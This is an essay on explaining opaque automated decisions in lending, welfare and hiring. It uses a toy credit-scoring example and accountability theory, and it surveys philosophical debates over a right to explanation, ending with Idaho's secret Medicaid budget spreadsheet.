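# Explaining black-box automated decisions to secure accountability and reduce harm

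## Black-box decisions and the case for explaining them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation reaches wholly or partly with a computer system. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sift job applications, and public agencies use them in welfare, housing and immigration. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that the people who need to judge a decision cannot see how the system got from its input to its output, or cannot understand what they see. Many researchers in computer science, law and philosophy argue that these people need an explanation, which is information about how or why the system produced its output. They argue that without one, nobody can hold the organisation to account and its errors go uncorrected.

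Concern about black-box decisions is older than machine learning. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program relied on surnames and places of birth, and it discriminated against women and ethnic minorities. The paper also cites a study of 500,000 records from the three large American credit bureaus, whose scores differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers. That difference can mean tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage, and a consumer who sees only the scores cannot tell which is accurate, if any. The range of systems has since widened. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) covers models that score people, language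 models that write assessments of them, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions for an operator.

### From a score to a decision

A lender wants to know something it cannot observe, namely whether an applicant will repay. What it has is data: income, existing debts, credit history. Its developers train a model on past borrowers, and the model turns a new applicant's data into an estimated probability of repayment. The lender then picks a cut-off. In the notation of Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, the lender approves when

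p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the applicant's data as the lender holds them, p̂ is the model's estimate, and τ (tau) is the threshold. Each symbol marks a place where things can go wrong. The data on file may be false, and the estimate may be poor. The threshold is a different matter, because no fact about borrowers fixes it. A high one turns away people who would have repaid and a low one lets in people who will default, so someone at the lender has to choose how much of each error to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues call this an ethical decision, and it remains one even if the model is excellent.

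Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish a recommendation, which a person may ignore, from a decision, which changes who gets what. They point out that most "decision tools" only recommend. A bank clerk may enter the data, a back-office employee may act on the risk figure, and another firm may have written the software. For accountability, the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and answers for the result, whether or not it built the system.

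A toy lender makes the parts visible. It scores applicants by the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years at address

with money in thousands, and it approves anyone who reaches 50. Ana has an income of 30, a recorded debt of 6 and 2 years at her address. Her score is 60 − 18 + 2 = 44, and the lender refuses her. A real model may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that fits on a line. The toy rule stands in for it, so that one can hold any explanation Ana receives against what the system in fact does. Ana herself never sees the rule. And the debt of 6 is the figure in the lender's file, which need not be what she owes.

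### Three sources of opacity

The usual classification of opacity goes back to a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the technical knowledge to read it, or because it is too complex for even experts to understand.

Even technically simple automated systems can be kept secret. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, but trade secret protection prevents them from doing so. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an applicant for a rental subsidy in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated it because a third party owned the software.

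Organisations defend secrecy on two main grounds, and New York City's school officials have used both to withhold details of the lottery that matches pupils to schools. The first is that people who knew the rule would game it by manipulating their data. Cofone and Strandburg find this plausible less often than organisations suggest. Disclosure invites serious gaming only if the system relies on loose stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, if people can alter the characteristics in question, if they can do so with little effort or expense, and if the change raises their score without making them more deserving. An applicant to the toy lender who learns that debt weighs heavily and pays some off isn't gaming the system, because she has become a safer borrower. The second ground is trade secrecy, which is supposed to protect investment in new products. This is a weak reason when a public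 agency has already paid a firm to build a bespoke system, but it has some force for an off-the-shelf product in a competitive market.

Lack of technical knowledge is the most ordinary of Burrell's sources of opacity. Reading code is a specialist skill that most loan applicants lack. If the lender showed Ana the toy rule, she could work through it with school arithmetic, but she could not understand the files of a real scoring system.

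Complexity is harder to get around, because it is a barrier for the developers too. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains that developers of a machine-learning system choose its general architecture, learning procedure and data, but the learning procedure sets the values of the system's many internal parameters. Developers can print out those values, but the parameters interact in nonlinear ways, so knowing every value still does not let anyone follow how a given input produced a given output. A system's size can create a similar problem for an institution, since a regulator might understand each component but lack the staff to review how they all combine.

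Zednik also draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know the elements that matter for explaining it, and which elements matter depends on what the person has to do. The toy model is therefore a black box to Ana but not to whoever wrote it.

How much an explanation can help depends on why the system is opaque. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) observes that software which generates explanations can help with ignorance and complexity, but that deliberate secrecy is a harder problem. A better tool for describing the rule won't persuade an owner who wants to hide it. Cofone and Strandburg think the literature overstates technical opacity. Even when nobody can follow the model's inner workings, its owner can disclose what data it was trained on and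 the main design choices. Cobbe and colleagues add another cause, which they call unwitting opacity. The people who commissioned and ran the system never thought to record the reasons for their decisions, and analyzing the model can't recover those reasons.

Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may not know, or may not admit, why one applicant seemed more solid than another. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) grants this but notes that automated systems make decisions at scale, and that people tend to think technology is more objective than it is, which makes them less likely to question it. So the case for explaining automated decisions doesn't depend on human decision-makers ever having been transparent.

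### What counts as an explanation, and for what

Tajouri and colleagues separate global explanations, which describe how a system behaves across all inputs, from local ones, which concern a single output. For the toy lender, the formula and the cut-off of 50 are a global explanation, and an account of how Ana got 44 is a local one. Neither replaces the other, because Ana can learn little from the formula until she knows which figures the lender put into it, and a regulator could not learn from an account of her 44, however accurate, how the lender treats people who have just moved house.

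Explanation also differs from justification. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that her income is below the required threshold. Even if this is true, she may remain unpersuaded because she does not know who set the threshold or why. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, instead apply the term justification to whether an organisation should be using the model at all, for everyone it affects. This includes whether the model is reliable, whether it is fair and whether it measures what it claims to. They place the burden of answering these questions on developers and decision-makers, since an ordinary applicant cannot run a validation study. In either sense of justification, a lender could accurately explain how it applies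 an indefensible rule without justifying it.

How Ana can use an explanation depends on whether she accepts the refusal. If she thinks it was correct and wants to know how to get a loan next time, she is seeking recourse. If she thinks the lender got it wrong and wants it to reconsider, she is seeking contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues define the two terms by this difference in starting point. Huang and Grote add that recourse is forward-looking and cooperative, since the lender may be happy to tell her how to become a better customer. Contestation is backward-looking and adversarial, and an organisation that has made a mistake may prefer that she never finds it.

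Information that helps someone get a better outcome next time can be useless for contesting the decision, and vice versa. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant. "One more internship would have got you an interview" is helpful advice but no ground for complaint. "You would have got an interview if you were white" is a strong ground for complaint but useless as advice. Offering recourse also implies that it is up to the affected person to change, which is misleading when the fault lies in the decision.

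### The argument and how strongly to read it

The claim that ties all this together appears in compact form in the opening sentence of Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. Accountability and the reduction of harm, they write, depend on many different stakeholders being able to question such systems and to get answers that they can understand, that bear on their concerns and that they can use. For a medical system those stakeholders would include the physician who has to defend a recommendation, the patient who has to decide whether to follow it, the staff who give the treatment, the developers, and outside legal agencies. Suresh and colleagues take the claim as a starting point and spend their paper on a framework for describing what such people know and need. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it runs roughly like this:

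1. Organisations use black-box systems for decisions that matter to people, and some of those decisions are wrong.
2. Holding an organisation to account requires a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an electorate, that can question its conduct, judge the answer and impose consequences.
3. Nobody can question or judge a decision without information about how it came about.
4. The people with cause to ask differ in what they know and what they want, so information that serves one of them may be useless to another.
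5. People who get information they can use will find errors and have them corrected, and fewer people will come to harm.

All these parties must therefore be able to question the systems and get answers they can use. This is meant to secure accountability and reduce harm, but either can happen without the other. The toy lender might find a mistake in Ana's file during a routine check and correct it without telling anyone, which would repair a harm without any accountability. Or it might answer every question a regulator asks about a refusal that then stands, which would provide accountability without reducing harm. So evidence that explanations improve accountability does not show that they reduce harm, or vice versa.

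How strong the argument must be depends on whether explanation is supposed to be necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) comes close to calling it necessary, arguing that when a system causes harm, it must be possible to trace the system's reasoning in order to diagnose the failure and assign responsibility. Two ways of checking a system give reason to doubt this. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe cryptographic techniques that let outsiders verify that an organisation applied one pre-announced rule consistently in every case, even while parts of the system stay secret. Huang and Grote note that the standard way to establish a model's reliability is to measure its errors on data with known outcomes, which doesn't require looking inside the model. But neither check would tell Ana whether the lender had her debt right. For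 that, she needs to know at least what figure it used. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) rightly treats a record as the minimum, since one cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded. Much of the dispute about necessity depends on whether such a bare record counts as an explanation, which is partly a question of words. The claim that explanation is necessary is hard to deny if any information about how a decision arose will do, but it looks false as a general claim if an explanation has to describe the model's inner logic.

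An explanation is not enough to secure accountability. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a lottery. Its code may show that the draw is random and fair, but cannot show whether the organisers ran the draw once or ran it many times and announced the result they liked. An explanation is not the same as source code, but it has a similar limit, because a correct account of the toy rule would not prove that the lender had applied it to Ana. Cobbe and colleagues also object that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it or in careless assumptions about its use, and an account of the model alone will miss them. As *Record Sufficiency* acknowledges, a full record gives Ana something to argue with but creates neither a right to argue nor a procedure for doing so.

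Finale Doshi-Velez made the modest version of the case when the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard released *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). She spoke of the need to hold AI systems accountable and added that "Explanation is one tool toward that end". Few people would disagree, but the claim is weak because it leaves open when explanation works and whether another tool would work better.

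Stated more exactly, the argument is that an explanation can both secure accountability and reduce harm only if it is faithful to the system, honestly selected by the party that gives it, understood by the person who receives it, usable as evidence of error, and backed by someone with the power to compel a correction. An explanation with a narrower purpose doesn't have to meet all of these conditions. If Ana only wants a loan next year, true advice that she can follow is enough, and nobody has to compel the lender to do anything.

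## How an explanation is meant to make a decision-maker answerable

People often use "accountable" loosely, as praise, so Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposes a narrower meaning that an observer can check. An actor is accountable if it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question it and judge its answer, and the actor may face consequences. When a lender refuses a loan, the lender is the actor and has to explain and justify the refusal. The effect of its explanation depends on whether the forum can question and judge it, and whether the lender may face consequences.

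### From an account to a consequence

The actor first tells the forum what it did and what resulted, and gives its reasons, especially after a failure. Bovens insists that the actor must be obliged to do this, formally or informally. An organisation that tells the public whatever it likes is engaged in publicity rather than accountability. The forum must then be able to question the actor if the information looks inadequate or the conduct looks illegitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

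Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens includes it, since without it the actor is only sharing information. He uses the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress for people but cannot punish anyone. A consequence can be a fine, a resignation or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose it. For example, an audit office may expose waste that only parliament can stop, by pressing a minister to press the agency.

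Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. If the toy lender published its whole scoring rule, possible forums could use it, but none would have to examine it.

Ana's refusal shows that the process can fail at several points. Suppose that one debt in her file belongs to somebody else and that she really owes 4. With the right figure, her score would be 60 − 12 + 2 = 50, which is enough. If the lender tells her only that her application failed, she never learns that it used a 6. If it sends her the figures from an address that accepts no replies, she can see the mistake but can't question anyone about it. A clerk might agree with her but have no authority to reopen the file. She could threaten to bank elsewhere, but the lender has already turned her away and loses nothing if she does. The figures help her only if they reach somebody who can order a new decision or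 make it expensive for the lender to refuse one.

Bovens distinguishes at least five accountability relationships according to the forum. He had public bodies in mind, but Cobbe and colleagues apply the scheme to automated decisions by companies as well. For the toy lender it might look like this:

| Relationship | Forum | What the forum judges by | What it would need from the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
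| Political | Voters, elected representatives, parties, the media | Political aims and values | Who gains and who loses under the rule, and why that is acceptable |
| Legal | Courts | Detailed legal standards | The data and the rule behind Ana's refusal, and evidence that both were lawful |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, supervisory authorities, ombudsmen | Statutes and prescribed norms | Records of many decisions, error rates, and the procedure for checking data |
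| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Codes of acceptable practice | How its analysts built and tested the model |
| Social | Customers, charities, interest groups | Their own expectations | A plain account of what counts against applicants and which groups it affects most |

Because these forums apply different criteria, they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. A court might find that the lender broke no law in counting debt so heavily, while a debt charity might find the rule cruel. No single explanation would serve both. More information does not always help, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can overwhelm a forum with material it cannot use, sometimes on purpose.

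The forums also differ in power, and those closest to the affected person tend to have the least. Courts can compel an actor to appear. Most ombudsmen and audit offices can enforce little themselves, but they report to a minister or parliament that can. Accounts to customers and interest groups are largely voluntary, and Bovens doubts that they always count as accountability, since these groups often cannot judge or sanction anyone. Publication still seems to have had some effect in one case he mentions. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports online, and although there was little evidence that many parents acted on them, head teachers increasingly felt obliged to answer for their schools in public. But head teachers work in one community and under an inspectorate, and a lender with a million anonymous applicants may feel no such pressure.

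A forum also has to find the right actor, which is hard when a credit bureau, a software firm and several of the lender's own staff all contributed to Ana's refusal. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can assign responsibility to the organisation as a body, to its most senior official, to every member, or to each person according to their contribution. Courts and supervisory bodies often choose the organisation, which means they don't have to identify individuals. Bovens thinks it is morally more adequate to judge individuals by what they did, but this requires knowing who did what, which nobody can learn from an explanation of the model. So it makes sense for Ana to pursue the lender and leave the lender to pursue its suppliers.

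### Causes and reasons

Bovens requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct. A true account of what caused a decision may explain it without justifying it. If the lender tells Ana that her debt took 18 points off her score, she can still ask why debt should count three times over.

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that software tools for explaining models mostly give the causes of a decision and leave out the reasons for it. People readily see purposes behind behaviour, and in classic psychological experiments they attributed intentions even to geometric shapes that moved in certain ways. When a system refuses them something, they take the refusal to express what the institution behind it wants, and they ask whether the refusal is right, which a list of the most influential inputs doesn't tell them.

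Kolářová and Schmude also explain that the justification states the norm the decision-maker claims to follow, while the causal account provides a record for checking whether it did. Suppose the toy lender says it judges people only on their ability to repay. Anyone who knows the formula can point out that it also gives a point for every year at the same address, so a person who has just moved scores lower than an otherwise identical neighbour. The lender must then show that moving house is relevant to affordability, change the formula, or stop making the claim. Nobody could make this challenge without knowing both the norm and the formula.

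They also claim that justifications help people accept unfavourable decisions, which is less clearly a benefit. They cite a 2019 project in which community members helped design a system for distributing donated food and became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. But the community members had also chosen the priorities, so having a say may have influenced them more than hearing reasons did. Acceptance can also weaken accountability. If a well-written justification persuades Ana to accept a refusal based on someone else's debt, the lender avoids a challenge it should have faced.

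One of Kolářová and Schmude's own examples shows how thin a justification can be. It concerns a system the Austrian employment service planned to use for rating jobseekers' prospects. The sample sheet tells jobseekers which ethical principles guided the system's development by listing those the service itself had announced. Kolářová and Schmude note that a further sheet could describe whether the system meets these principles. That second sheet matters more, because an institution can easily list good principles.

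If Ana accepts the rule and only wants to show that she owes 4, the causal account is enough. She needs a justification when she disputes the rule itself, the cut-off, or the use of a score at all.

### Misdirected blame

An explanation can also lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about explanations that software generates after a decision. It starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means responding to the reasons that person acted on. Software that prints "refused because of high debt" looks as if it had a reason. People may then see it as more capable and deliberate than software that gives no explanation, and blame it instead of the developers who designed it.

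The affected person may also be wrongly blamed. If Ana learns what she could have done differently, it may seem that she controlled the result all along and that a second refusal would be her own fault. Lima and colleagues regard this control as mostly an illusion, and they warn that developers could exploit it to shift blame onto both the software and the applicant. Pamuk makes a similar complaint in *Beyond Transparency* about counterfactual explanations, which show what change in a person's data would have altered the decision.

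The evidence supports only some of this. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This shows that people will blame software, but they do so whether or not it explains its decisions. The claim that explanations make matters worse is an inference from Scanlon's theory and from findings that people blame systems more when they seem capable and intentional. Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, and they recommend models that people can understand directly and binding regulation of developers.

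Bovens's model suggests a partial remedy, which is to name the decision-maker in the explanation. Software cannot be the actor in an accountability relationship, because nobody can oblige it to appear before a forum or penalize it. A sentence like "the system assessed your application as high risk" therefore leaves the actor out. The lender could instead write "we refuse applicants who score below 50, and we chose to count debt three times", which makes it clear that the lender has to defend the choice.

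It also matters who receives the explanation. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose hiring software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If Herbert follows the ranking without knowing the reasons for it, he may be responsible for rejecting April, but he can deny responsibility for discriminating against her. Once he has the system's reasons, he can no longer plead ignorance. Baum and colleagues conclude that human decision-makers often need such reasons before others can properly hold them responsible, and that the prospect of blame will make them more careful.

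So information can fairly burden Herbert, who has the power to act on it, even if the same information might unfairly burden April. A company could still create a scapegoat by putting a junior employee in Herbert's role to take the blame. It has less to gain from this if a forum holds the company as a whole responsible.

### Why people might be owed an explanation

Several philosophers argue that decision-makers owe people an explanation, even if something else would work better as a means to accountability. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this duty on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected.

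Vredenburgh follows Scanlon in treating rights as limits on the discretion of the powerful. To justify a right, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that its burdens are tolerable. She argues that the interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* cannot obey rules he doesn't know or appeal against a charge nobody will state. Washington, D.C. put its teachers in a milder version of that position in 2009, when it introduced a scoring model to identify poor performers. The city fired some teachers, who could find nobody to tell them why.

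Vredenburgh defends necessity with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Because Behm had bipolar disorder, his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants lack such help. To judge whether a "red" score is objectionable, an applicant also needs to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

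Behm's case supports explanation less than it seems to. His father, a lawyer, was able to file a formal complaint with one piece of evidence and no explanation from any employer, so the other applicants might equally be lacking a lawyer. Vredenburgh partly addresses this by including access to free experts and advocates in the right to explanation. She has in mind people like the caseworkers who, before Indiana automated its welfare process, helped claimants find out which form or signature was missing.

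She also asks relatively little of decision-makers. They owe a general description of the rules and the main reasons for them, but need not reconstruct how the model computed each result. She cites an Australian system that sent welfare debt notices based on the assumption that people earn their income evenly across the year. Many recipients had seasonal or irregular work, so the assumption was false for them. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own case.

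Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that whoever controls a widely used system can shape the lives of people who have no comparable control in return. For example, the head of the company that sells the COMPAS risk score could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. Formerly, no individual could do this without going through legislatures and courts. Lazar argues that such power needs legitimate procedures and proper authority even if its holders use it well. When that power amounts to governing, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether it meets those standards, and they can't do so unless the powerful explain themselves.

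Lazar therefore means a duty to the political community at large, and treats Vredenburgh's case for an individual right as a separate, complementary argument. A duty to the community covers harms that no individual would have much reason to complain about. For example, a platform's policy on what to promote can shape a country's public debate, even if demoting any one post matters little to anyone. Such a duty also requires a fuller explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar as requiring those who govern with such systems to disclose the decision rules and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons.

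How far this applies to Ana's lender is uncertain. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, and his examples are government agencies and social media companies. One small lender among many has power over Ana but hardly governs her. A firm whose score every lender relied on would come much closer to governing her.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue instead that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. Their argument has an advantage over Vredenburgh's because it doesn't depend on whether Ana could do anything with an explanation. A lender that cannot tell whether its system took the relevant facts about her into account may already have wronged her.

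### Explanations that create dependence

Pamuk shares Lazar's concern with democratic control but thinks the usual explanations do little for it and may do harm. Telling someone which change would have produced a better decision enables her to bring that decision about, but it also gives the institution power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as stop drinking or move to a new home. With so much at stake, the parents would have to comply, and they would have no way to question whether the change had anything to do with the child's safety.

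Publishing technical details doesn't solve the problem, because the public then depends on experts to interpret them, who often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk of maltreatment for children reported to a Pennsylvania county. The county was unusually open about the tool, publishing much of its data, sharing its methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about the results. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while another team found racial disparities in its predictions and concluded that the disparities in practice were smaller only because staff distrusted the predictions. According to Pamuk, this openness has led to academic debate but not democratic judgment, because county officials have never defended the choices and trade-offs behind the tool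 in a public forum.

Pamuk proposes that officials give what she calls a system-level justification. They would have to defend the target they set, the errors they were willing to accept, and the way the system distributed benefits and burdens. Her best evidence is from the United Kingdom, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. This explanation let people connect the aim with its effects, and two senior officials resigned after protests. Pamuk adds that the algorithm was lawful, so purely legal accountability would have corrected nothing.

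This was an exceptionally favourable case because a whole year group received its results at once, could compare them, and had angry parents. Refused borrowers are scattered and mostly don't know of each other. Even with the grades, it is hard to say how much the stated reasons added to an outrage that the results alone might have caused. Pamuk acknowledges that such justifications need an engaged public and effective ways of sanctioning officials. Her proposal also leaves a gap, because a national debate about credit scoring would not tell Ana that her file contains a stranger's debt.

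### Double standards and missing reasons

The most familiar objection to requiring explanations is that it holds machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Huang and Grote associate this objection with a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues and with more recent critics of a right to explanation. As they report it, the demand for transparency goes far beyond what anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice, and this double standard leads to badly designed institutions. For instance, an agency might keep an inaccurate human procedure because nobody would ask how it worked.

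The objection succeeds against a demand for the model's inner workings, since nobody asks a loan officer what happened in her brain. But Vredenburgh doesn't make that demand, and her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, with or without computers. She also points out that the law often requires human decision-makers to give reasons. Official British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, expects employers to have clear rules and to record why they acted. According to Kolářová and Schmude, she observes in a 2024 paper that people seldom care about the exact thought process behind a human decision either. They want to know whether norms, values and legitimate goals support it. The same standard can apply to a lender whether a clerk or a model produced the score. It may still require more effort where machines are involved because, according to Pamuk, automation removes the official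 with whom a person could have argued.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) asks why people want explanations of automated decisions. She finds that they want to judge whether the decisions are fair, keep control over their own lives, and detect wider social harm. For these purposes they often need to know the reasons for a decision, and an opaque system may not have any, even when we can tell which factors affected its output. If someone steals a car, an engineer may be satisfied to learn how the window broke, but a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it. Taylor thinks much of the demand for explanation resembles the friend's question. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

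Pamuk's argument is strongest if the reasons for a decision have to come from the model, but many can come from the organisation that uses it. Kolářová and Schmude note that people decide whether to use a model and which criteria it assesses, and that these choices are fully explainable even when the model is not. Someone at a lender, for example, chose to predict repayment and set the cut-off, and can say why. Some questions will still remain unanswered. If a model trained on past borrowers gives people lower scores because of where they shop, the lender may be able to say only that such people have repaid less often. Pamuk concedes that more disclosure may not close this gap, which is why she wants officials to justify the system as a whole. That is reasonable to ask of a government, but it won't satisfy a borrower who asks why her shopping counted against her.

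Outcomes also cannot replace every explanation, since a good overall record would not reveal the wrong debt in Ana's file. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that in some cases only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision. They consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. In most other cases, they argue, an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They apply this argument to explanations of whole systems as well as of single decisions.

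Much depends on how rare the exceptions are, which is an empirical question, and on whether rarity matters. Vredenburgh requires the interest behind a right to be widespread, but not that others violate it often. Most people never need a lawyer to defend them against a criminal charge, yet few would conclude that the right to one is unfounded. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that a criminal conviction is far worse than most automated decisions, and that giving everyone explanations for the sake of a few errors may cost more than checking the data properly. That reply is serious where the stakes are low, but it has less force if an explanation is just the few figures the lender used, which cost almost nothing to send.

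Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that affected people could use the explanations they receive. According to Huang and Grote, they argue that interpreting an explanation of an algorithm correctly takes both statistical training and knowledge of the field, which laypeople cannot be expected to have. Vredenburgh's free experts could fill this gap, but relying on them brings back Pamuk's worry about dependence. An expert can meet both concerns by working for the affected person, as a union representative or a legal aid lawyer does, and having no ties to the company that built the system. The argument is also weaker when the explanation consists of simple facts, since Ana can see that she doesn't owe 6 without knowing any statistics.

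Some critics of Vredenburgh want a right to explanation but think she has given it the wrong basis. Huang and Grote count Dishaw (2025) among those who hold that informed self-advocacy cannot support the right without a more basic principle. Dishaw also maintains that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision, so the lender could not answer Ana by citing the model's average accuracy. If Dishaw is right, Pamuk's system-level justification is not enough for the individual, and Taylor's problem of missing reasons becomes more serious, because the lender cannot avoid it by defending the system in general.

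### What a decision-maker owes

Almost by definition, a decision-maker must explain itself to be accountable, because explaining is part of what Bovens means by accountability. The objections show that it has to explain its own conduct, including the data it relied on, the rule or model it applied, and its grounds for using them. An organisation can account for all of these without anyone understanding every parameter of the model, so people do not need to see the model's inner logic to hold someone responsible.

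The affected person is not always the right one to receive and act on the explanation. She is usually best placed to spot a false fact about herself, but badly placed to judge whether a model is valid or whether its errors fall unfairly on one group, and a regulator or court has more power to do something about either problem. Cobbe and colleagues object that it is not clear why members of the public should have to evaluate models that they have little choice but to submit to. An individual right to explanation can therefore cover only part of what accountability requires, and Vredenburgh herself describes it as one right in a larger package. If there is no appeal, she writes, an explanation of why the state denied someone benefits cannot overturn the denial, and an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one.

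It is an open question whether individuals have a right, in the strict sense, to the part of an explanation meant for them. The case is good for the facts and the rule behind a decision with serious consequences, because the person has a strong interest in knowing them and providing them is a small burden. The case is weaker for a personalised account of how a complex model weighed all its inputs, which may be burdensome or impossible to produce, or useless to the person who receives it.

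For some decisions, nobody can give an adequate account. Taylor argues that because reasons are hard to obtain, attention should shift to outcomes. Vredenburgh instead holds that when the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. She allows more abstract explanations when the institution is distributing benefits. She counts credit as an entitlement, so on her view a lender that could not give Ana a usable account of its rule would have to decide another way.

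## How an explanation is meant to prevent or repair harm

Explaining a wrong loan refusal reduces harm only if the explanation leads someone to act differently, whether a clerk, the applicant, a regulator or the lender's management.

Someone inside the organisation may stop a bad output before it takes effect. Suppose a clerk at the toy lender sees from the explanation that Ana's recorded debt lowered her score by 18 points, remembers a bank letter showing a smaller debt, and holds back the refusal. To stop the refusal, the clerk needs to know something missing from the data, and to have the time to check it and the authority to overrule the score. Experiments give mixed results on how well explanations help people spot bad outputs.

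If the refusal goes out, Ana may still get it corrected. But she has to prove the error to someone who can reopen her file, and do it in time, because a new decision a year later won't get her the flat she wanted to buy.

Correcting Ana's file doesn't help anyone else. If the credit bureau has been mixing up people with the same surname, one complaint looks like an isolated mistake, and only a run of similar complaints points to a fault in the system. Someone has to collect and compare the complaints, and then whoever controls the system has to change it. A lender that quietly settles each complaint may never compare them or get the system changed.

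The lender may also take more care because it expects to have to explain its decisions. A manager who will have to defend giving debt triple weight has a reason to test that weight first. But this works only if the manager expects someone to ask, expects a bad answer to have consequences, and finds it easier to improve the rule than to reword the answer.

Courts and official inquiries have documented four cases in enough detail to test these ideas. All four are failures, because when a clerk stops a bad refusal, there is no case for a court to review. They are therefore better evidence of how repair works or fails than of how often explanations prevent harm.

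### A secret spreadsheet in Idaho

Idaho uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor records what help a person needs, and software turns the answers into a budget that caps the cost of the services. The US District Court for the District of Idaho described the calculation in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the lawsuit over this software. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer, a rule of the same form as the toy lender's. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

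From 2011 the state sent people notices of sharply lower budgets. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), the plaintiffs' lawyer told a US Senate committee about a man whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. The state's assessor had noted that the man would lose skills and independence if he lost services. But assessors only described needs, and the software set the amount, so the assessor had no power to prevent this harm.

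When Eppink asked how the state had arrived at the new figures, its lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show the method to the dozen residents who were suing if they promised to keep it confidential, and that they refused. Accepting might have helped those twelve, but they could not have told anyone else on the programme about it. The court ordered disclosure within weeks of the lawsuit, and the method was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

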